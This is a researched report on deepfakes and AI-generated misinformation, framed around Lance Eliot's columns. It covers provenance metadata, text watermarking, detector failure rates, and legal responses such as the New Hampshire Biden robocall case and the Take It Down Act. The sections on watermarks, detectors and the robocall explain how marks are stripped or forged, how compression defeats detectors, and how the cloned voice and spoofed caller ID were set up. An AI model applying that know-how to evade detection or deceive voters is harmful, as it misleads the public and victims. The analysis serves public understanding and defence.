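# Lance Eliot on deepfakes and AI-generated misinformation

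## Lance Eliot and what is known of his columns on fake media

Lance Eliot is an AI consultant in California who writes a column on AI ethics and law for the business magazine Forbes. He runs the consultancy Techbrium, which advises law firms about AI, and he has also written for legal newspapers and hosted a podcast. Deepfakes fall well within his column's subject. They are images, audio clips or videos made or altered with AI to appear to record something that did not happen. The usual proposals for dealing with them are detection software, hidden watermarks that mark AI output, and new laws, all of which raise ethical or legal questions.

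Eliot's Forbes columns were not available for this report, and no interview, talk or article by another writer was found that quotes him on deepfakes, watermarks or elections. It is therefore unknown how much he has written about fake media, whether he thinks detectors work, whether he would make watermarks compulsory, which election laws he supports and what evidence he relies on. However, public summaries of 25 of the columns and some of his statements in other outlets give a partial picture of how he approaches remedies for harmful AI in general. One of his newspaper columns also deals with a dispute over digital images in court.

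### Deepfakes, generative AI and misinformation

Deepfakes are a product of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023) explains that an algorithm learns the patterns in a dataset and then uses them to generate new content that resembles the original. Software can create a fake portrait by generating a face from scratch, blending several similar faces, or putting one person's face into a picture of another. In 2023, makers of fake video mostly applied these techniques to each frame and stitched the frames together. A speech deepfake is a recording that sounds like a genuine person talking.

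The 2023 paper uses "deepfake" only for AI output that resembles humans and their actions, whereas *Deepfake Media Forensics*, a 2025 survey, applies it to highly realistic AI-generated images, audio and video of any kind. The wider usage suits a discussion of public misinformation better, since a fabricated photograph of a burning building can mislead people even if nobody appears in it. The survey also gives examples of the damage. In 2024, an 82-year-old retiree invested 690,000 dollars in a cryptocurrency scheme after believing a fake video of Elon Musk promoting it, and lost everything. Fraudsters also deceived the British engineering firm Arup that year by impersonating its chief financial officer.

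Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Some organizations define the term more narrowly. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* uses "disinformation" for falsehoods created and spread on purpose to manipulate an election, and "misinformation" for the same material when people unaware of the deception pass it on, so a fake clip can change category as it spreads. The broader definition doesn't require guessing the motives of everyone who shares a clip. In law, however, intent can decide whether someone has committed an offense.

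### Eliot's background

Most public information about Eliot's career comes from short biographies that he appears to have supplied himself, since several outlets print nearly the same phrases. According to his author page at the National Law Review, a legal news site, he was a professor at the University of Southern California, where he headed an AI lab. The same page describes him as a former technology executive, venture capitalist and partner in a major consulting firm who "recently served as an invited Stanford Fellow." The fellowship, which was not a faculty post, was at CodeX, Stanford Law School's center for legal informatics (the study of how computers can handle legal information), according to New Law Journal's *Dr Lance Eliot*. Neither biography gives dates for the professorship.

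His audience figures also come from these biographies. According to the National Law Review page, the Forbes column has had more than 8.1 million views. An earlier version of the biography, in LawNext's *Lance Eliot*, lists 6.8 million next to a post from March 2023. Neither biography breaks the views down by column or includes a statement from Forbes. If the figures are right, Eliot has a large readership, but they don't show whether his columns are accurate or how many of the views went to pieces about fake media.

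Eliot's published work outside Forbes is mainly about self-driving cars and the use of AI in legal work. He published a book on driverless cars in 2017 and *AI and Legal Reasoning Essentials* in 2020. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) sets out a scheme for grading how independently a machine can reason about law. This expertise is relevant to how courts and legislatures should respond to AI. It is less obviously relevant to media forensics, the technical work of finding out whether a recording is genuine, and none of the biographies lists experience in that field.

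### The Forbes columns of spring 2022

The largest public sample of his Forbes writing is on *Lance Eliot*, his profile on Thinkers360, a website where companies can book consultants and speakers. The page is promotional and counts his position as a Forbes columnist as an award. But it also lists 25 columns he published between March 24 and June 15, 2022, roughly two a week, each with a summary of one to three sentences. The summaries use "we" for the columnist, so the wording is probably Eliot's own.

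No title or summary in the list mentions deepfakes, and all 25 titles mention self-driving cars. In this period, Eliot usually took a general problem in AI ethics, such as accidents, bias or auditing, and worked through it again with autonomous vehicles as the example.

It is risky to infer much from the absence of fake media, because the list ends in June 2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to CIVICUS, deepfakes became easier, cheaper and faster to make when easy-to-use generative AI platforms arrived, so a columnist had less reason to write about them in the spring of 2022 than a year later. Eliot's subjects changed with the technology. On March 30, 2023, he published a Forbes column on whether ChatGPT would undermine attorney-client privilege. He may well have written about deepfakes at some point too.

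Several of the 2022 columns discuss remedies for misbehaving AI systems, not for fake media. The most drastic is AI disgorgement, in which a government authority orders an AI system destroyed in response to wrongdoing. In the summary of his May 9, 2022 column, Eliot notes that authorities are using this power more often and asks whether destruction is proper and whether it is "realistically feasible." The summary does not include his answers.

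Destroying a system takes it away from customers who did nothing wrong, which may be out of proportion to the offense. It may also be ineffective, because copies may survive on other machines, and a developer who keeps the training data and code can build a close replacement. A regulator could therefore have a good legal case for disgorgement and still achieve little by ordering it. It is useful to judge the fairness and effectiveness of almost any remedy separately, since a remedy can have one without the other.

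Eliot also returned several times to the idea of using AI against AI. In his column of March 28, 2022, he proposed that ethical AI could monitor unethical AI and try to deter it from acting up, but warned that this "can be tricky and care is needed." On May 16 he considered adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make an AI system fail. He observed that such attacks usually come from wrongdoers but might also be useful against "evil AI." On June 15 he discussed a proposal to deliberately build toxic or biased AI to help find and cope with other toxic AI. He called this "one controversial posture" and explained the reasoning with the proverb that it sometimes takes one to know one.

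An AI that oversees another AI can check output faster than people can, and far more of it, but it also makes mistakes that someone has to catch. In a column of May 2, 2022, Eliot called the idea that AI is infallible a "nonsense belief" to which people cling. He does not apply that point to the overseeing AI in his summaries, and it would be a stretch to read them as support for deepfake detectors. A detector also examines the output of other software, but it estimates where a file came from, while the system Eliot had in mind polices how another AI behaves.

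Eliot is more favorable toward oversight by people and institutions. On April 11, 2022, he welcomed the AI risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was then drafting, and on April 14 he called UNESCO's agreement on AI ethics "mightily important." These documents guide companies but don't bind them, so a company can endorse the principles and ignore them in practice. On June 9 he called this problem "AI ethics-washing" and wrote that people who falsely claim to follow ethical AI "need to be called out." Auditing could help catch them, but in his May 12 column he described AI auditing as still in its infancy and often overlooking ethics, though he predicted that it would become vital.

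In the summaries, Eliot is usually willing to consider a remedy but has a reservation about it. The summaries are too short to show how he weighs the two. A sentence written to attract readers may also pose a question more dramatically than the column answers it.

### Writing on law and evidence

The Daily Journal's archive page *Lance Eliot* lists 71 columns that he also wrote for the California legal newspaper between July 2020 and December 2022. None of the titles mentions deepfakes, watermarks or elections. A few concern the legal control of AI, including "Adapting our laws to rein in AI before things get woefully out of hand" from July 2021. That title suggests that he wanted legislators to act early. In a June 2021 column, he praised the "treasure trove" of soft law on AI, meaning guidelines and principles that nobody can enforce in court.

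Global Legal Post's *Dr Lance Eliot* summarizes a February 2022 article in which Eliot argued that people often exaggerate the powers of AI but that lawyers who embrace it can still benefit. He has hosted the podcast *AI & Law* since 2020, and one directory lists 103 episodes totaling about twelve and a half hours, or about seven minutes each. In a July 2023 episode he made a related point, explaining how AI can produce "legal nonsense" by reading too much into the law. Such unintended errors can mislead people as deliberate fakes can, but his published description of the episode does not extend the point to images, audio or video.

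Another episode from that November bears on legislation as a remedy. In it, Eliot (2023) argued that lawyers will use AI to find loopholes in the law, and that regulators and lawmakers will respond by enacting more laws. The first prediction is plausible, because people are slow to search long statutes for gaps and faster software should find more of them. The second is less certain, because a legislature may lack the time or the votes to close a loophole, and a court can sometimes close one by interpretation. Eliot's one-line published description of the episode gives no example or time frame. If he is right, statutes on any subject would need regular amendment, but he did not single out laws on deepfakes.

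Eliot's closest column to the subject of altered media is about the trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Wisconsin. In November 2021, the prosecution wanted to enlarge drone images on an iPad so the jury could see them better. According to eDiscovery Today's *Judge Says No Pinch-to-Zoom of Images Without Expert Testimony* (2021), defense attorney Mark Richards objected that Apple's software creates "what it thinks is there" when a user zooms in. Judge Bruce Schroeder then ruled that the prosecutors had to bring in an expert to prove that zooming did not distort the images.

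The objection has a technical basis, whatever its merits in that case. A digital image has a fixed number of colored dots, or pixels, and software that enlarges it has to fill the space between them. Simple methods repeat or average the neighboring pixels. AI-based methods predict plausible detail from the images they were trained on, and they can add shapes the camera never recorded. Such an enlargement is not a deepfake, because nobody is trying to show an event that did not happen. But both raise the question of how much of a picture comes from the camera and how much from the software.

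Eliot (2021), in *AI aIgorithm and techno-babble momentarily flummox Rittenhouse trial*, complained that nobody in the courtroom debate seemed to know how the image-enlargement software works. He pointed out that such programs typically rely on highly technical algorithms, some of them based on AI. eDiscovery Today, writing on the same day, also treated the episode as a matter of lawyers' and judges' technical competence. Eliot's remark about AI concerns enlargement software in general and does not establish that the zoom function on the iPad in question used AI or changed anything important in the images.

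The ruling required the prosecutors to show that the enlargement they offered was faithful, rather than requiring the defense to show that it was false. That protects a defendant from misleading pictures, but it also lets a party easily cast doubt on genuine footage when nobody present can explain the technology. An expert could settle much of the matter by comparing the enlargement with the original file. A suspected deepfake often has no original to compare it with, so the examiner has to work from the file alone.

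## Detecting and watermarking AI-generated media

Most people who come across a suspicious clip can look into where it came from, then check it for signed metadata or a hidden watermark. If that doesn't settle the question, they can run detection software or ask a forensic examiner. None of these checks can prove on its own that an event took place.

### Source and context

Checking the source means finding the earliest copy of a clip and whoever posted it, then comparing what it shows with other footage, maps or witness accounts. This can expose a fake that looks perfect, as well as a genuine video with a false caption, which pixel analysis will miss because the footage is unaltered.

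In June 2025, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran. Within minutes, a grainy black-and-white video of an explosion at the prison entrance was circulating on X. Experts told CBS News that it might be AI-generated, partly because the sign above the door was wrong. Anyone with an older photograph of the entrance could have spotted the error. But the strike was real, so a viewer who checked only whether the prison had been bombed might have trusted the clip.

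The same check works on a phone call. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast* that someone had used a clone of his voice to call an attorney working with him on a sensitive case. The call came from Farid's number. The attorney grew suspicious and called Farid back, and they agreed on a code word for the rest of the case.

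Context checks fail when there is nothing reliable to compare the media with. If two people are secretly recorded in a room, there may be no other witness to what happened, and early reports of a breaking event are often wrong.

### Provenance metadata

Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how someone made and edited it. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. A camera or program that follows the standard writes the record and signs it cryptographically. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that tampering with the record breaks the signature. Older kinds of metadata, such as the Exif data in most photographs, have no signature, and anyone can edit them.

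A valid signature shows who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. The content can still be false, because a photographer can sign a picture of a staged scene. The signature's usefulness therefore depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer.

The most common problem is that the provenance record is missing. Taking a screenshot, re-saving a file or converting it to another format can remove the record, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. The device that signs the record can also be insecure. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance without secure hardware, and that personal computers are especially hard to protect because their owners control the software. An attacker might also attach a misleading record to a genuine photograph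 to make it look synthetic.

Provenance is probably more useful for defending genuine material than for catching fakes, because news photographers have good reason to sign their pictures and forgers have no reason to label their work as fake. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against a claim that a real file is fake. Google's Pixel 10 phone and some recent Nikon, Canon and Leica cameras support the provenance standard, though most existing pictures are unsigned.

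### How a text watermark works

A watermark sits in the content itself, so it can survive copying that removes metadata. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the green-list method for text. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from many candidates. Before each choice, the software feeds the preceding word and a secret key into a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green words, so the model picks them more often. The lists change from word to word, which hides the pattern from readers. Someone with the key can check for the watermark by recreating the lists and counting the green words.

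If half of all words are green, 200 words of unmarked text should contain about 100. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. A statistic called z measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above the expected one. For a text with 130 green words:

z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2

Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would have a count that high by chance. With 110 green words, z is only 1.4. About 9% of unmarked texts would score at least that high, so the result doesn't show that the text is watermarked. The calculation treats the words as independent, so a careful checker counts a repeated phrase only once.

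The same share of green words is stronger evidence of a watermark in a longer text. If 65% of the words are green, z is 4.2 for a 200-word text but only 2.1 for a 50-word text. A lower threshold produces more false positives. A teacher who treated a z of 2 as proof would wrongly accuse about 20 of every 1,000 students who wrote their own 200-word answers.

Rewriting weakens the signal because the words a person substitutes are green only about half the time. Predictable passages carry little signal even before rewriting, since raising the scores of green words changes nothing where only one word fits.

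### Anthropic's watermark and Masnick's objection

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several next words would do, a model ordinarily picks one with a random number. The watermark computes that number from a secret key and the preceding few words, so someone with the key can later test whether the choices match. It does not favor a fixed set of words. Anthropic compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice, where the moves are as good as random to the players but anyone who knows pi can recognize the game afterwards.

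Anthropic reports that its internal tests found watermarking had no effect on content, creativity or readability. Google DeepMind had earlier compared user ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini answers and found no statistically significant difference. Both companies ran these tests themselves, though Google DeepMind's used ordinary Gemini traffic.

Like the green-list method, the mark works less well on short or predictable text. Computer code usually carries less of it than prose, because a program often needs one exact term. Text that Claude has only lightly proofread may contain too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected, while a translation by Claude carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every word. The mark contains nothing that identifies the user.

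By December 2026, the watermark covered Claude's newest models and many older ones, according to Anthropic's help page. The detector was still in private preview. Eligible organizations, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some businesses, could apply to use it.

Anthropic says it uses the watermark because it has to comply with the EU's labeling rules for AI content, and it signed the accompanying code of practice in July 2026. It says it applies the watermark worldwide because it lacks a "durable way to scope it by region."

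In a Techdirt post of August 20, 2026, Mike Masnick objected that a watermark reduces every kind of AI use to a yes-or-no question. Masnick uses AI to review and edit his articles but not to write them, and he expects hostile readers to accuse people like him of cheating. He notes that the EU code does not require marks on text that a model has only cleaned up, translated or spellchecked. He also doubts Anthropic's explanation for the worldwide rollout, since websites routinely restrict features by country. He concedes that separating generated text from edited text would be complicated.

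Anthropic's own account supports his main point. A detected mark does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, so an accuser who treats the mark as proof of authorship will sometimes be wrong. Restricted access to the detector limits such accusations for now, but Anthropic plans to widen access. Masnick's point about regional limits is less convincing, because a customer in Texas can publish Claude's text in Paris.

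Masnick also argues that the law addresses a threat that never really materialized, since "deepfakes aren't really much of a problem." This claim is hard to reconcile with frauds like the one against Arup, though a text watermark would not have stopped a fraudster who impersonated an executive.

### Marks in images, audio and video

For other media, an encoder makes tiny changes to the image or sound, and a decoder later checks for them. Young and colleagues distinguish robust watermarks, which should survive ordinary alteration, from fragile ones, which become invalid after mild changes and so can reveal editing. A robust watermark can hold an identification number that links to a stored copy of the signed provenance record. If a social media site strips the metadata, a checker can use the watermark to recover the record and verify its signature. The Microsoft team considers watermarks and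 signed provenance records more reliable together than either is alone.

Google's SynthID watermarks text, photos, audio and video, according to industry coverage cited by the United Nations University. OpenAI attaches signed C2PA records to the images it generates, as *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) notes. Claude adds signed C2PA records to supported image files.

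Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to be able to remove even the best hidden watermarks, and novices can already remove visible logos. Attackers may also forge a watermark on genuine media. A public decoder would help people check content, but it would also let attackers test their attempts against it, so companies have a reason to restrict access.

A missing watermark doesn't show that content is genuine. Its creator may have used an open-source model that adds no mark, or later editing may have destroyed the mark. The checker may also be looking for the wrong company's mark, since Anthropic's key can't identify text from another firm's AI. Someone planning a fraud has reason to choose a tool that leaves no mark, so checking for watermarks is least useful against the most dangerous fakes.

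### Detectors

A detector is software that estimates from a file's content whether AI made it, usually after training on real and generated examples. It does not need the cooperation of whoever made the file. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a file counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but wrongly flags more genuine files.

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the items it flags. Suppose 1% of 10,000 items are fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. It flags 95 of the 100 fakes but also 495 of the 9,900 genuine items, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16%, are right.

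The result depends heavily on how common fakes are. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed internet content is fake. If half of the 10,000 items were AI fakes, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. But Farid's estimate may include fakes that weren't made with AI. The share of AI fakes must also differ between a news archive and an anonymous video account, and an operator who doesn't know that share can't tell how far to trust a flag.

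The 95% in the example is also generous. Young and colleagues speculate that proprietary detectors could reach roughly that accuracy on output from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Detectors do much worse under conditions closer to real use. In *Reality Perception Gap* (November 2026), Liu, Luan and colleagues tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-manipulated. They repeatedly compressed the videos to imitate reposting on social media. With thresholds set to flag 1% of genuine videos, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes.

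The best detector under that condition, WaveRep, caught 14.1% of the fakes. At those rates, it would flag 14 fakes and 99 genuine items in the earlier example, so about one flag in eight would be correct. Another detector, D3, caught 74% of the fakes at its default threshold but wrongly flagged 44% of the genuine videos.

These failures occur partly because compression erases the faint traces that many detectors rely on. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, WaveRep fell from strong performance to near chance after five rounds of re-encoding. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) found a similar drop with fake videos of crises. One group of detectors, built on language models that can process video, caught an average of 46% of the fakes before simulated social media sharing and 1.4% after it.

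Detectors also learn the peculiarities of their training material. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) set video detectors to flag 5% of genuine clips on their own benchmarks. Every detector then flagged at least 15% of the clips in at least one other collection of real footage. A vendor's false-positive rate may therefore not hold for a newspaper's or court's own recordings.

von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, found the same problem with photographs. They ran 12 research detectors on 9,115 real smartphone pictures (one detector, for reasons of cost, on only 738). With thresholds based on older AI images, several detectors wrongly flagged 11% or less. With thresholds based on modern AI images, the same detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. Part of the increase comes from the method, which sets each threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. A detector that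 can barely recognize modern fakes then makes many errors of both kinds. A stricter threshold doesn't rescue them, though. When allowed to flag 5% of genuine images in a modern test set, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the fakes. The phone pictures came mostly from older models, so the study reveals little about the heavier AI processing in current phones.

Some commercial tools do better. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 systems on 79 fake and 21 genuine images chosen to be difficult. Neural Defend caught 99% of the fakes it judged and wrongly flagged three genuine images. Reality Defender caught 84% and wrongly flagged two. The other three commercial services flagged no genuine images but caught only 25% to 35% of the fakes. With 21 genuine images, one mistake changes the false-positive rate by almost five percentage points, so the ranking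 is more informative than the exact rates. Good results on images may not carry over to video. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) found that several commercial tools performed reasonably well on political images from social media but much worse on political videos.

Young and colleagues point out that people will trust the most accurate detectors most, so a fake that one of them misses could do the most damage. Eliot's general warning against treating AI as infallible also applies to detectors, so a flag is more useful as a reason to investigate than as proof that something is fake.

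### Human viewers and forensic examiners

People without special training are not a reliable backup. Liu and colleagues showed 22 of their clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists. The viewers were right 54.7% of the time, while calling every clip fake would have scored 54.5%. They mistook about a third of the genuine clips for AI-generated ones, and the specialists did no better than the students. The researchers had removed cues that might give the fakes away, so the test was harder than much casual viewing.

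In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) used cleaner material and had 87 viewers judge 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips without sound. The viewers were right 60% of the time overall. They recognized 79% of the clips AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had generated from a written description. They also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI. Viewers who learn to be suspicious may simply reject more genuine video.

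AI-generated voices are also hard for people to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

*Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back* (Kupferschmidt, 2026) describes how the forensic examiner Farid checks whether shadows, reflections and movements obey geometry and physics. He also looks for traces that generators leave and that remain measurable after a file is compressed or resized. In court, he told Scientific American, he shows the judge and jury the specific trace he found rather than asking them to accept a computer's verdict. The other side can then challenge his reasoning. Farid puts great weight on avoiding false positives, and compares a tool that raises too many to a car alarm that everyone ignores. A false positive could also help someone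 dismiss a genuine recording, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend.

Farid co-founded GetReal, which sells deepfake detection, and this commercial interest makes his doubts about his own abilities more striking. In June, PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) summarized a New York Times profile in which he said, "I feel like I'm going blind." He had begun to fail the tests he uses to study whether people can tell real media from fake. The following month, Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported that he said deepfakes were evading tools he had created.

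*The World's Leading Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes*, Saslow's profile of Farid, opens with a video that appeared to show an American missile hitting an elementary school in Iran. Farid had just reviewed dozens of convincing fakes of bombings and other disasters, and at first he was nearly certain that this was another. A missile did strike an Iranian school, killing more than 150 people, according to CBS News. This doesn't prove the video was genuine, since someone can fake footage of a real event, but it shows how much is at stake if an expert dismisses a video on instinct.

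PYMNTS reports that Farid told his students he remained confident in his abilities, but that each investigation takes time. He put the half-life of an average social media post at under 90 seconds and said, "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over." A court can usually wait for a careful analysis, but much of the public may accept a fake as fact before he finishes one.

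## Election misinformation and the legal remedies

A fake that appears two days before an election can mislead voters before anyone has checked it, and any penalty comes months or years after the vote. This happened in New Hampshire in January 2024, when thousands of people received a phone call in a voice like President Biden's.

### The New Hampshire robocall

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, reconstructed the scheme from emails and an interview with the political consultant behind it, Steve Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed a script to a street magician he knew at 8:57 a.m. on Saturday, January 20. The magician used ElevenLabs voice software and sent back two versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work.

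Kramer also wanted the calls to show a number that people would answer. He searched federal campaign filings and chose a number connected to a former state Democratic chair, who was leading an effort to write in Biden's name on the primary ballot and knew nothing about the scheme. On Sunday evening a calling company, Voice Broadcasting, dialed a list of likely Democratic voters. By 7:12 p.m. it had placed 9,581 calls. The cloned voice used one of Biden's favorite words, "malarkey," and urged people to "save your vote for the November election." Voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November.

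The state attorney general announced an investigation the next day, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). Criminal charges against Kramer followed on May 23, and the FCC proposed fining him $6 million the same day. Kramer gave no substantive reply, and the FCC imposed the fine in September. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million. The FCC had first sought $2 million, according to WBUR (2024).

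The FCC fined Kramer for the false caller ID, not the cloned voice. It had to show that he knowingly displayed a misleading number and intended to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC considers that a cloned voice can be further evidence of that intent. This law would not have applied if Kramer had called from his own number.

The criminal case against Kramer failed in June 2025, when a jury acquitted him of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. He had admitted arranging the calls and testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that Kramer argued the voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a straw poll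 the national party hadn't sanctioned. His lawyers added that Biden wasn't a declared candidate and that the message never gave his name. The verdict doesn't show which argument persuaded the jurors, but both depend on how the statutes define an election and a candidate rather than on the use of AI.

Three voters and the League of Women Voters did better in a civil suit. They sued under the federal Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and New Hampshire election law, according to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) with two calling companies. All three corporate defendants settled, according to Free Speech For People, which helped bring the suit. Kramer never responded, so in November 2025 the court entered a default judgment, ordering him to pay each voter $7,500 and banning him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the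 country. A default judgment is weak guidance for contested cases, though the court had earlier refused a request by two of the companies to dismiss the suit, so the voters' legal theory had survived one challenge.

Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer would pay neither the voters nor the FCC. The agency can't collect a fine by itself. If someone refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue.

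Prosecutors have an easier case when someone clones a voice to steal money. The US Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) describes a man who imitated a popular streamer, partly with AI, to defraud investors of about $260,000 in cryptocurrency. Fraud law covers lying to get money, whatever technology is used. Someone who makes a deepfake of a politician telling voters to stay at home usually takes no money from them, so prosecutors need an election law that fits the facts.

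### Effects on elections

The FCC did not have to prove that the robocall kept anyone at home, and whether deepfakes change election results is a separate question. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that the large effects many people predicted for 2024 did not occur. They cite a study of two million WhatsApp messages in India, which found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral messages. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election. In the United States, about 6% of the News Literacy Project's examples of election misinformation involved AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's elections.

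Part of their explanation is that campaigns find it hard to change votes by any means. In one experiment, 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. A deepfake also has to compete for attention, and most people get their political news from a few sources they already trust. Those who want false stories can find plenty without AI, and a real photograph with a false caption often works as well as a deepfake.

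Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election is often cited as the counterexample. Two days before the vote, a fake audio clip that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay reply that distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling probably explain both the clip's popularity and the result. The case doesn't settle the matter, because nobody can know who would have won without the clip.

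The 2024 counts are good evidence against a flood of deepfakes, but they have two weaknesses. Fact-checkers can count only the fakes they recognize, and the most convincing ones are the easiest to miss. Even a small share of content can also include an influential fake. The New Hampshire recording would count as one entry, although it went out in more than 9,000 calls. Simon and Altay accept that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones. A close local race is therefore a more plausible target than a national election.

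Experiments give more reason for concern about AI-written falsehoods. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested articles based on real foreign propaganda on Americans. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with its main claim, compared with about 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read a version by GPT-3, a model from 2020. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This finding weakens Simon and Altay's suggestion that language models may persuade best when the evidence supports their claims.

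Neither experiment tested deepfakes, and the participants had agreed to take part. In an election, a propagandist must first get people to read the article or talk to the chatbot. The results therefore don't refute Simon and Altay's main point that attention is scarce. But Simon and Altay wrote about a period when convincing video took more effort, and they concede that deepfakes may replace some cruder fakes as they become easier to make.

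Campaigns for the 2026 US midterms used deepfakes. In October 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee posted a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader, saying words he had given to a news outlet. Because the quotation was genuine, a viewer could have checked the words and still come away with a false idea of how he said them. One advertisement doesn't show whether deepfakes affected the November 2026 results. To measure an effect, researchers would have to compare voters who saw such fakes with similar voters who didn't.

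### The liar's dividend

The existence of deepfakes also makes it easier for politicians to dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Donald Trump relied on it in August 2024, when he claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a large crowd at a Detroit airport. The crowd was real, and reporters and other people at the rally had filmed it.

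The tactic may work less well against video than against text. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, whose experiments Simon and Altay cite, found that politicians could regain some support by calling a true scandal story false when people had only read about it, but that this largely failed when people had seen a video. Simon and Altay add that politicians have always denied embarrassing facts, and that voters' existing trust in them probably matters more than the excuse. Trump's claim was also easy to check, because thousands of people were at the rally.

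### Removing intimate deepfakes

*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counted 71 laws, proposals and policies on false and harmful content worldwide in 2025, up from 11 in 2016, excluding those of individual US states. Earlier measures often banned "false information" in general, while newer ones more often target a particular harm, such as election interference or sexual images shared without consent.

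Since May 2025, the US Take It Down Act has made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. The law covers convincing AI fakes. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors.

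A victim can request the removal of such an image without waiting for a prosecutor or getting a court's approval. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't. The victim must sign the request, identify the image, and state in good faith that its publication was not consensual. Two days is fast for a legal remedy, but most people who will ever see a post may have seen it by then.

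The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Ohio. The US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes his campaign of calls, messages and web posts, and says he had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. Cole's (2026) *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that one woman received AI-made images of herself in sexual acts with male relatives. Federal prosecutors charged Strahler in June 2025, and he pleaded guilty in April 2026, according to Crime + Investigation. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in September 2026.

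Strahler's sentence is a poor guide to what the Act achieves on its own, because he also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, which carry much heavier penalties. The case shows that prosecutors can use the new offense alongside older ones, but the case took more than 14 months from charge to sentence. The removal rule probably matters more for most victims.

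Free-speech advocates object that the 48-hour limit invites misuse, as Cole notes. Someone could report a lawful image to get it removed, and a platform with two days to decide has little reason to refuse. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so deletion is the safer choice. The Act doesn't help a candidate when a deepfake shows them fully clothed, giving a speech that never took place.

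### Cloned voices on the phone

On February 8, 2024, 18 days after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. In general, a caller needs the recipient's consent before using such a voice to call a mobile phone. The FCC, state attorneys general and recipients can all take action over unlawful calls. A recipient can claim $500 for each one, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly.

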